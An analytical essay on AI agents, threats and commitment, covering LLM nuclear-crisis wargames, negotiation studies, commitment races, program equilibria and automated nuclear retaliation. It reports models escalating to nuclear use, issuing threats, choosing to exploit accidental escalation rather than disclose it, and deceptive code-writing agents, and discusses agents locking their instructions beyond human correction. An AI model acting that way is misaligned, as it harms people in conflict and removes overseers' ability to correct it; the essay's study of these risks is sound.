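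Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" were followed by de-escalation 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. Their threats were followed by de-escalation about equally often, although GPT-5.2 regularly failed to carry its threats out. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% of cases include opponents who neither escalated nor de-escalated. Determining whether threats helped or hurt would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

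Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached what he calls nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. He probably means nuclear signals, because in the same comparison he lists two copies of GPT-5.2 as going nuclear on turn six, and their game never went beyond a signal. Those copies also found each other credible, yet their game lasted all 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, went nuclear on the first turn. Each pair played only one game, so the differences could easily come from the models' other habits or from the scenario.

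### Wars that nobody chose

Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several limited strikes, three steps below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets".

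The LessWrong essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this part of the design because the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's totals for each model include them. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars ended the game at once, so the model had no chance to explain or to stop.

Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was accidental, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, much as players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma do when they can't tell a mistake from a betrayal.

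### What the 95% figure means

News coverage of the study focused on one number. Singer (2026), for example, writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95% is a share of games, not decisions. According to the LessWrong essay, even the most aggressive model chose limited nuclear strikes or a higher level of escalation in at most 11% of its actions.

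Payne uses 95% for two different things. In his main results, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Later in the paper, it is the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), repeats both claims.

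The second figure is arithmetically possible, and would mean that at least one side reached that level in every game except the one between two copies of GPT-5.2. But Payne counts any action at or above the step for a limited nuclear strike as nuclear use, and two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities. Payne reports three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be somewhat lower than 95%.

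The 25% figure has been misreported in a similar way, including by Payne. In the paper, it is the rate at which opponents de-escalated after anything from a nuclear signal upwards. Payne's article for his university, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), presents it as the rate after tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also applies it to cases where an enemy had used nuclear weapons.

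### Could the models have gained by conceding?

A test can detect a never-yield policy only if it includes cases where the agent would do better to yield. Payne's games had few such cases, if any.

Each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps. Suppose one country launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a hidden value of 80. The other loses territory if it responds with diplomatic protests, worth 3, and slightly more if it makes a symbolic concession, worth −5. Milder actions reduced losses on both sides, but the game could not end in a settlement, whatever either side conceded.

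A five-point lead won the game outright, and if time ran out, the side with more territory won. Even the 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which finished almost level, counts as a win for one of them. If both countries kept escalating, they damaged each other's forces, but one still won unless both ordered all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player trying to win therefore had little reason to concede, and had much less to fear from mutual escalation than a driver in Chicken has to fear from a crash.

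The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, three allies had said that they would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down. In another, the model playing the declining power was told that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally". A third included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation, which they had good reason to do because their instructions often described concessions that way.

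Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One was a cautious intellectual who had early setbacks in foreign policy and worried about looking weak. The other was a cunning risk-taker who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. Gemini was repeating its briefing when it wrote in one game that its reputation was "built on challenging the established order". *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper about negotiation research, argues that AI agents can reliably take on an assigned personality and keep it whatever the other side does.

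Payne replies that every model played both leaders, yet the models behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the leaders' personalities don't explain why Claude was more aggressive than GPT-5.2. It doesn't rule out the setup as the cause of the refusal to concede, because all three models refused and all three had the same briefings and scoring.

The claim in Payne's article that the models never gave ground is also doubtful. Under his rules, a side gave ground whenever it chose a milder action than its opponent. GPT-5.2 did this repeatedly in the games without deadlines, and lost all four of those it played against other models. It didn't choose any option labelled as a concession, but it let its opponents take territory instead of escalating.

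The sample is small as well. Even if 13% of such games normally included a concession, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 games. GPT-5.2's rise from no wins in four games without a deadline to six in eight with one could be luck, since a difference that large would occur about 6% of the time if deadlines had no effect on who won. The change in its behaviour is much less likely to be luck, because it reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

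Finally, no people played the same games. Human players might have ignored the eight concessions too, given the same rules and warnings. Payne cites an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

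### Other crisis simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) had already tested five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated wargames with eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

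A wargame from September 2026 gives the most direct evidence on whether models refuse to back down by nature or because of their instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again and carried out no demonstrations.

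Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. This instruction was close to a never-yield policy, since it left no room for compromise. The result suggests that escalation depends on the aims people give a model. An earlier essay, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), had attributed escalation to the models' training texts, which contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out that explanation. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because the players had no fixed list of moves and, at first, no set goals.

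Both explanations may be partly right. A model could have learned from its training texts how a country behaves when it insists on winning, but act that way only when a prompt puts it in that position.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

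The answers weren't very stable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a threat or a strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines, but a fixed policy of never yielding should produce steadier answers.

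Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options was too narrow by letting the models reject it and propose something else. In questions about arms control, the original options were to cooperate or not. Models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A fixed list of options can therefore make a model look more stubborn than it would be if it could propose its own terms.

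*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a prompt that favoured a strike even more strongly than those in Payne's games. Touchent told nine models that their leaders expected them to win a board game. They had one move left and the only nuclear weapons, and launching would guarantee victory with no possible retaliation. Some models launched almost every time, while others' decisions depended on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly, but never when the sides were level or it was ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning easily, but in none when given the same prompt in Japanese.

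GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these sets of tests, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of a nuclear strike in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues, advice in a crisis | Recommended a strike in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, final move of a board game | Launched in all 30 English runs, even when already winning |

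These tests measured different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, given this record, the model's behavior more likely depends on what kind of game the prompt suggests and what the user seems to want than on a general tendency to be stubborn or peaceful.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining were the most common outcomes in another set of AI simulations. When nuclear weapons appeared, the models usually limited their use.

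Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such wargames can expose failures but can't show that a model is safe enough to advise on a real crisis. Matlin also warns that the part of a simulation that determines what happens next can itself cause escalation, as Payne's accident rule did. If a model escalates after being told to win, its developers have found a problem they need to deal with, but they learn much less about what it would do under a different instruction from seeing it behave calmly in another game.

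### Do firm AI negotiators do better?

Ordinary bargaining is a fairer test of whether AI agents will yield, because both sides can gain from a deal and each has to give something up to get one. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated over several issues. They made concessions readily and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average.

Their deals were poor, though, wasting on average about a fifth of the value that the two sides could have shared. In all but about one of the 150-odd deals, the agents could have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet they failed to agree on it in 77% of deals. The agents lost this value because they gave things up without first finding out what the other side wanted, and stubbornness had little to do with it.

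Some agents yield too much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between companies in a supply chain, found that more capable models created more value and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal. An agent that signs such a contract would benefit from being firmer, but it only needs to refuse offers that are worse than no deal and can stay flexible about better ones.

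The best evidence on firmness itself comes from a large competition between AI negotiators, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Dominant agents, which were more assertive and hedged less, earned more points than others when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together. Dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes, so the competition only partly supports the idea that firm negotiators win more from each deal but close fewer deals.

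Whether a firm agent earns more depends on how many deals it loses by being firm. Suppose an ordinary agent closes 96% of its negotiations and makes $50 on each deal, for an average of $48 per negotiation. A firm agent that makes $60 a deal does better as long as it closes more than 80%. If its firmness also shrinks the total value of a deal from $100 to $90, its counterpart gets $30 instead of $50, losing $20 per deal while the firm agent gains $10.

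A company that looks only at its own agent's average result would still choose the firm agent. It would also have trouble noticing if other companies had done the same, because a string of failed negotiations could just as well come from bad luck or unsuitable partners. Professional negotiators sometimes soften when the other side gets upset or a long relationship is at stake. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes AI negotiators as able to stay dominant when faced with emotional appeals and to start each new negotiation unaffected by the last. If its instructions are too tough, an agent may therefore lose deal after deal until somebody changes them.

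## Would AI agents that can bind themselves race to do so?

When an AI negotiator is too tough, its owner can rewrite its instructions. If the owner or the agent has locked those instructions, nobody can soften them. Other agents that know this have to take its demands more seriously, so locking can be tempting.

### What software changes

| What software allows | Why others may believe the commitment | What happens if it was a mistake |
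|---|---|---|
| Fixing the code so that nobody can alter it | The agent can't lose its nerve | The mistake lasts as long as the commitment does |
| Copying the code | Others can run a copy and see how it behaves | Every copy makes the same mistake |
| Inspecting the code | Others needn't take the agent's word | Someone may find the mistake in time, or exploit it |
| Acting without human review | Nobody can call off a threat | Nobody can stop an error |

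Inspection is the only one of these that can make both a commitment more believable and a mistake easier to correct. Fixed code and the absence of review make a commitment believable because they leave no chance to reconsider it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents.

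The ability to make credible promises can serve good or bad ends. An AI system could credibly promise to erase private information, whereas a person can't forget on demand. But a ransomware gang would collect more if victims could be sure of getting their data back.

Human review can fail even when it formally exists. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

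Many promises that AI agents make don't bind them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls a promise empty if the agent has no way to carry it out in time. For example, a customer service agent may say that a colleague will call you back when it has no way to get one to call. A chatbot's vow never to accept less than $60 from anyone would also be empty if the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations.

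### Why an agent might bind itself too early

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the best-known argument that AI agents would race to bind themselves. It concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

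When two such agents meet, the one that has already bound itself can largely control what the other does, like the driver who has thrown away his steering wheel. This works only if the other agent learns of the commitment while it is still free to respond. The outcome therefore depends on what each agent knew when it bound itself, not on which did so first. If A binds itself on Monday and B binds itself on Friday without having heard about A's commitment, B hasn't given way to A.

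Each agent has a reason to bind itself before it learns about the others. It also has a reason not to think about them too carefully, because working out what another agent has probably committed to can have the same effect as being told. But learning about the others is also how it would find out which commitments are safe to make.

Suppose two agents are dividing $100. If both study each other first, they get $50 each. If one binds itself while the other is still studying, it gets $70 and the other settles for $30. If both bind themselves before studying each other, there is a 30% chance that their commitments clash and they get nothing. Otherwise they get $50 each, so each agent gets $35 on average.

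Binding early is then better whatever the other agent does. It brings $70 instead of $50 if the other waits, and an average of $35 instead of $30 if the other binds early too. Both agents therefore bind early, although each would have had $50 if both had waited. If the chance of a clash were above 40%, an agent that expected the other to bind early would do better to wait, and the game would become Chicken.

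Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents would see the danger and weigh it, but that the advantage of moving first would still make them commit sooner than they otherwise should, before they are as wise as they could become. He thinks people seldom ruin each other this way because they can't summon lifelong resolve at will, whereas a program can alter its code. As an example, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

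Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, and the argument applies only to agents that reliably give way to commitments. It isn't clear that current models do. In Payne's crisis games, opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of explicit threats, though the rules gave them little reason to. A race to commit against opponents like these would win very little and cause many crashes.

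### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can also end up in conflict without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows. When they meet many years later, they go to all-out war.

The two standards can differ. Suppose A and B must agree on how to share ten hours of computer time before either can use the computer. A has enough work for all ten hours, but B has only five hours of work. Each agent gets one point for every hour it can use.

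The Nash solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that is five hours each, which gives a product of 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most ten hours and B at most five, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is 6⅔ hours for A and 3⅓ for B.

Either answer is reasonable. If B also had ten hours of work, five hours each would clearly be fair. B would use no more than five hours under that split, so a follower of Nash sees no reason to change it when B has less work. A follower of Kalai and Smorodinsky thinks the side with more to gain should get more.

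| A's standard and demand | B's standard and demand | Total demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, 5 hours | Nash, 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, 6⅔ hours | Kalai–Smorodinsky, 3⅓ hours | 10 hours |
| Nash, 5 hours | Kalai–Smorodinsky, 3⅓ hours | 8⅓ hours |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, 6⅔ hours | Nash, 5 hours | 11⅔ hours |

The demands clash only in the last row, where each agent holds the standard that favours it. If each agent chose its standard by tossing a coin, the demands would clash a quarter of the time. They would clash more often if the agents already knew roughly what they would be bargaining over and tended to choose the standard that suited them, as Roth's subjects may have done with their lottery tickets.

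If A and B are bound only to refuse unfair splits, the computer stands idle and they both get nothing. If each is also bound to punish a bully by destroying 20 hours of its work, both end up at −20 hours. They would lose this much because their demands overlapped by 1⅔ hours, and each would sincerely believe the other had started it.

### Would better reasoners avoid the race?

Some defenders of updateless reasoning reply that competent agents would never race. Committing first helps only if the other side gives way, and an agent that has chosen its policy in advance, as in the blackmail cases, needn't give way just because the other side committed first.

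Suppose someone who has visibly bound himself demands $6 out of $10, and you think $5 would be fair. You can accept with a probability just under five in six. If you accept 80% of the time, he averages $4.80, less than the $5 he could have had by asking for half. You average $3.20, whereas you would get nothing if you always refused.

The same rule would limit the damage in the quarrel over the computer. When A demands 6⅔ hours, B can accept just under 75% of the time, so that A averages just under five hours. About a quarter of such deals would then fail, rather than all of them.

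This reply describes a different kind of agent from Kokotajlo's, so it doesn't refute him. It does locate the problem in how agents respond to commitments, which developers might be able to influence. But partial refusal, like outright refusal, deters only opponents who expect it, and every refusal against anyone else costs you $4.

A second reply, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that agents would not be in much of a hurry. An agent mainly has to commit before it looks at the others' commitments, so it can think for as long as it likes provided it doesn't look. It can use this time to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with theirs, and penalties that stay small if its guess is slightly wrong.

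In the essay's example, two agents divide a pie, and each demands 51% without seeing the other's demand. Each first cuts the other back to 49%, then destroys half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other agent's shortfall, which triggers another penalty half as large, and both end up with 47%.

This rule destroys three times the amount by which the demands overlap. If both agents demand 55%, each is left with 35%, and if both demand two thirds, nothing remains. A and B, whose demands overlap by 1⅔ hours, would lose five of their ten hours. This is better than war, but it is still a large loss for an honest disagreement about fairness.

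Agents need the extra penalties to discourage the other side from gambling on a high demand. If an agent only cuts the other side back to 49%, the other side can safely demand 70%, because it gets the full 70% if the agent asks for 30% and still gets 49% if the agent doesn't.

Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception under which it gives way to any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. This would avoid pointless fights, and it couldn't encourage more opponents to commit, because the exception excludes anyone who responds to it. But if many agents added this exception, committing without thinking would become advantageous after all. A commenter on the same essay had already argued that a clever agent could disguise itself as a thoughtless one, so others should refuse to give way to either. The author now claims only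 that the penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* disputes the idea, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to coordinate. One reason it gives is that updateless agents can have trapped priors, which are starting beliefs that keep them from using the information that would correct those beliefs.

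For example, suppose two updateless drivers are playing Chicken, and going straight is the better bet if the chance of a crash is below 10%. Each starts out 95% sure that the other will swerve, so each plans to go straight. Each could check what the other has committed to, but a driver who is known to check and then give way gives others a reason to commit to going straight. Both therefore decide in advance that nothing they learn will change their plan, and they crash. More intelligence would have helped them only if it had also given them better starting beliefs.

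*Open-minded updatelessness* adds that an early AI system might commit before it has thought of some important possibility. The essay proposes agents that reconsider their commitments when they become aware of such a possibility.

The first two replies make a race look avoidable, but both assume that agents have roughly compatible expectations about each other. I know of no good argument that systems built separately by rival companies or governments would have such expectations.

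### Agents that read each other's code

Agents could form better expectations if they could read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

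In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ordinarily both should defect. But if both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each gets 3. A player who switched to a different program would face a defector and get at most 1.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving. Programs can therefore support an outcome in which both drivers swerve and get 0, but also one in which A always wins and B always swerves. Readable code makes a fair agreement possible, but the players still have to choose the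 same agreement, and A and B could disagree about which one to choose, just as they disagreed about the computer.

Comparing programs for an exact match is also fragile. Adding a comment that does nothing is enough to make the other program defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this would lower each player's score by 2 points. In Chicken, a program that swerves only for its exact copy has to go straight against everyone else, so two drivers whose programs differed by one comment would crash.

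*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses sturdier designs. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Another cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain stops after 20 programs on average and always ends in cooperation. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

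All this requires that the players share a programming language, that every program reaches a decision, and that the code they read is the code that runs. The last condition is especially hard for AI models to meet, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a short program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, avoided this problem by having language models write short programs to play on their behalf. They first tested how well 12 models understood such code by having each model read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the programs' descriptive titles were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

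Newer models are probably more accurate. But 88% accuracy would have been just short of the 91% needed to make it worthwhile to refuse a $100 demand backed by a threat of $1,000 in harm. Predicting how an agent will respond to a threat may also be harder than this test.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other and rewrite them over ten rounds. The agents could see each other's real code. Those told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than those opponents. In a simulated population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and persist. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

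### Handing retaliation to a machine

Governments could use software to commit themselves to nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system partly automated this. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

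*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether removing that person would make a threat more effective. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

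They ran the experiment three times, twice with members of the British public and once with Members of Parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read only one version, while the MPs read both.

| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of a nuclear launch | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, up from 10.9% |
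| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | None; about 39% in both versions | Down about nine percentage points |

The first study used the starkest wording, stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies. In those studies, automation still made the public think a launch was more likely, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was less certain.

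The MPs' answers are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down but didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with whoever was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to excuse to voters if the threat was automated. With only 117 MPs, I don't put much weight on either explanation.

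Even the automated threat often failed, with 42% to 47% of people in the first study supporting defiance, depending on the version. An MP who put the chance of a launch at 39% and still wanted to defy Russia would have to think that abandoning Estonia was at least 39% as bad as a nuclear strike. Some people may believe that, but others probably gave a number without working out what it implied.

The participants also didn't have to wonder whether the system was real, as an actual government would. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that states are unlikely to share the source code of their launch systems, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The threatener therefore loses the advantage of inspection but still runs the risks of fixed code and no review. It also has a reason to bluff by announcing a system it hasn't switched on. Schwartz and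 Horowitz argue that a bluff might still work, since an opponent may back down if it thinks there is a reasonable chance the system is real.

Automation also removes the person who could recognize a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be an error and didn't pass the warning on. Suppose an automatic system has a 1% chance each year of launching on a false alarm. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such launch is 26%. If two rivals each have such a system, the chance that at least one of them launches is 45%.

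In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. This might discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also make the threat more effective, because an opponent that fears an accident has another reason to back down.

Some limits on automated launch already exist. Singer notes that American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control. Russia has made no such commitment, and it inherited Dead Hand and may still operate some form of it.

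## Which commitments resist exploitation without causing escalation?

An officer who can stop an automatic launch makes a disaster less likely but also makes the threat easier to doubt. Most alternatives to never yielding have this problem, because they give an agent some way to avoid the worst outcome, and an opponent who knows about it may try to exploit it.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

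One reply to the commitment-race argument was to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. For example, suppose a responder in the standard ultimatum game thinks $5 each is a fair split of $10.

If he offers her $3 and she accepts with probability 0.70, he averages $4.90, so he gains nothing by being greedy. Across the other offers in the table, each extra dollar he asks for lowers his average by five cents.

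| Offer to responder | Chance she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 82.5% | $4.95 | $3.30 |
| $3 | 70% | $4.90 | $2.10 |
| $2 | 61% | $4.85 | $1.21 |
| $1 | 53% | $4.80 | $0.53 |

The method is most useful when two people honestly disagree about what is fair. If each thinks he or she deserves $6 of $10, the responder believes the proposer should get $4. When he demands $6, she accepts about 66% of the time, so he averages $3.96, just under the $4 she thinks is fair, and she averages $2.64. On average they lose about a third of the money, but two agents who never accept less than $6 would lose all of it.

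The method also works in Chicken. If the other driver has visibly bound himself to go straight, and you think the fair result is 0 each, you can swerve 90% of the time. He then averages −0.1, so he would have done better not to bind himself. You average −1.9, compared with −10 if you never swerve and −1 if you always do. You still crash the other 10% of the time, so the method is better suited to disputes over money than to actual driving.

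The idea goes back to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), an online post in which two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program will agree only to a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky thought the other program should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise everyone would offer it that deal.

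But suppose the first program sincerely thinks that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. The other can then safely accept a deal that gives the first program 11 and itself 10. Both get more than 8, but the first program gets less than the 12 it would have got from an equal deal, so it doesn't profit from its self-serving idea of fairness. Yudkowsky later used the random version in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction in which children learn to accept a 7-to-5 split of 12 sweets slightly less than six times in seven.

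A commenter on the 2013 post suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. Two people who each claim $6 of $10 would then get $4 each, for a total of $8, compared with an average total of $6.60 under random acceptance. But if one of them raises his claim to $7, he loses nothing and the other person gets a dollar less. He could do this out of spite, or threaten to do it.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure. Each player lists the outcomes in which it wouldn't feel exploited. The players consider only the outcomes on every list, and choose one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Such an outcome exists if the lists meet certain mathematical conditions. In one example, two players would score 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every point a player falls short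 of 1.1, it also insists that the other get a tenth of a point less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each.

All these methods require the responder to know what the proposer will do if she refuses. Suppose he can then get $4 from someone else. If she still accepts his demand for $7 with probability 0.70, he averages $6.10, so he gains by being greedy. To bring his average below $5, she has to accept less than a third of the time. Yudkowsky also noted this problem.

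Random acceptance needs a binding commitment as much as flat refusal does, because once the responder is offered $3, taking it is better than getting nothing. Others must also be able to check that she leaves the decision to chance. Both policies deter only proposers who expect them, but when a proposer doesn't, random acceptance usually costs her much less than flat refusal.

### Limited retaliation and forgiveness

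Replying with less force than you received stops a quarrel from growing only if you hold back enough. If the other side returns each blow 38% harder, as people did in the finger-pressing experiment, your replies have to stay below about 72% of the force you last received.

A fixed ceiling on retaliation can limit escalation even if you don't know how much the other side overshoots. If you never do more than $200 of damage at a time, an opponent who answers each blow with 38% more will never do more than $276 in reply. The quarrel may last a long time, but the blows can't exceed these limits unless the opponent abandons that rule.

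An attacker who knows the limit of your retaliation also knows the most he can lose. The limit should therefore depend on what he stands to gain, which may be far less than what you stand to lose. If a neighbour saves $150 by driving over your garden and does $1,000 of damage, a certain penalty of $200 is enough to stop him. If you catch him only half the time, the penalty has to be more than $300. But a $200 penalty won't stop someone who would gain $5,000. Huth found that states protected allies best by matching an opponent's moves without exceeding them, which supports this kind of restraint. Iran's mild replies before 2026 may show the danger of a limit that opponents think they can bear.

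Limiting the size of retaliation doesn't solve the problem of accidents. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long game, they cooperate only half the time, which is only slightly better than the permanent conflict that grim trigger causes.

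Players using generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperate after the other defects. If both do so after 30% of defections, they cooperate about 97% of the time despite occasional mistakes.

Strategies that forgive too often can be exploited. A player who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If he then returns to cooperation, he loses 3 points in the next round whenever the other player punishes him. If the other player forgives 30% of defections, he loses 2.1 points on average, so defecting leaves him worse off, but he would gain if the other player forgave more than a third. This limit depends on the payoffs, so a player who can't tell how much the other gains by defecting can't calculate it.

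In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 computer simulation of evolution, players close to strict tit-for-tat drove out habitual defectors. Players who forgave about a third of defections then replaced the tit-for-tat players. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found something similar in a 2012 experiment with people, in which a computer randomly changed some of the subjects' moves. When cooperation was worthwhile enough, many subjects waited for more than one defection before punishing and later returned to cooperation, and these subjects tended to do well.

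In both studies, the same players met repeatedly and a single defection did limited harm. A government can hardly ignore three in ten defections when each one is a nuclear strike, but it can wait for an explanation before it responds to a plane in the wrong airspace.

### Withdrawing a commitment when demands clash

An agent could also make a firm demand but promise to withdraw it if it clashes with someone else's. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, explains why agents might not want to make that promise. In its example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can check in time what the other has done. A system that would back down in a clash invites others to make conflicting demands.

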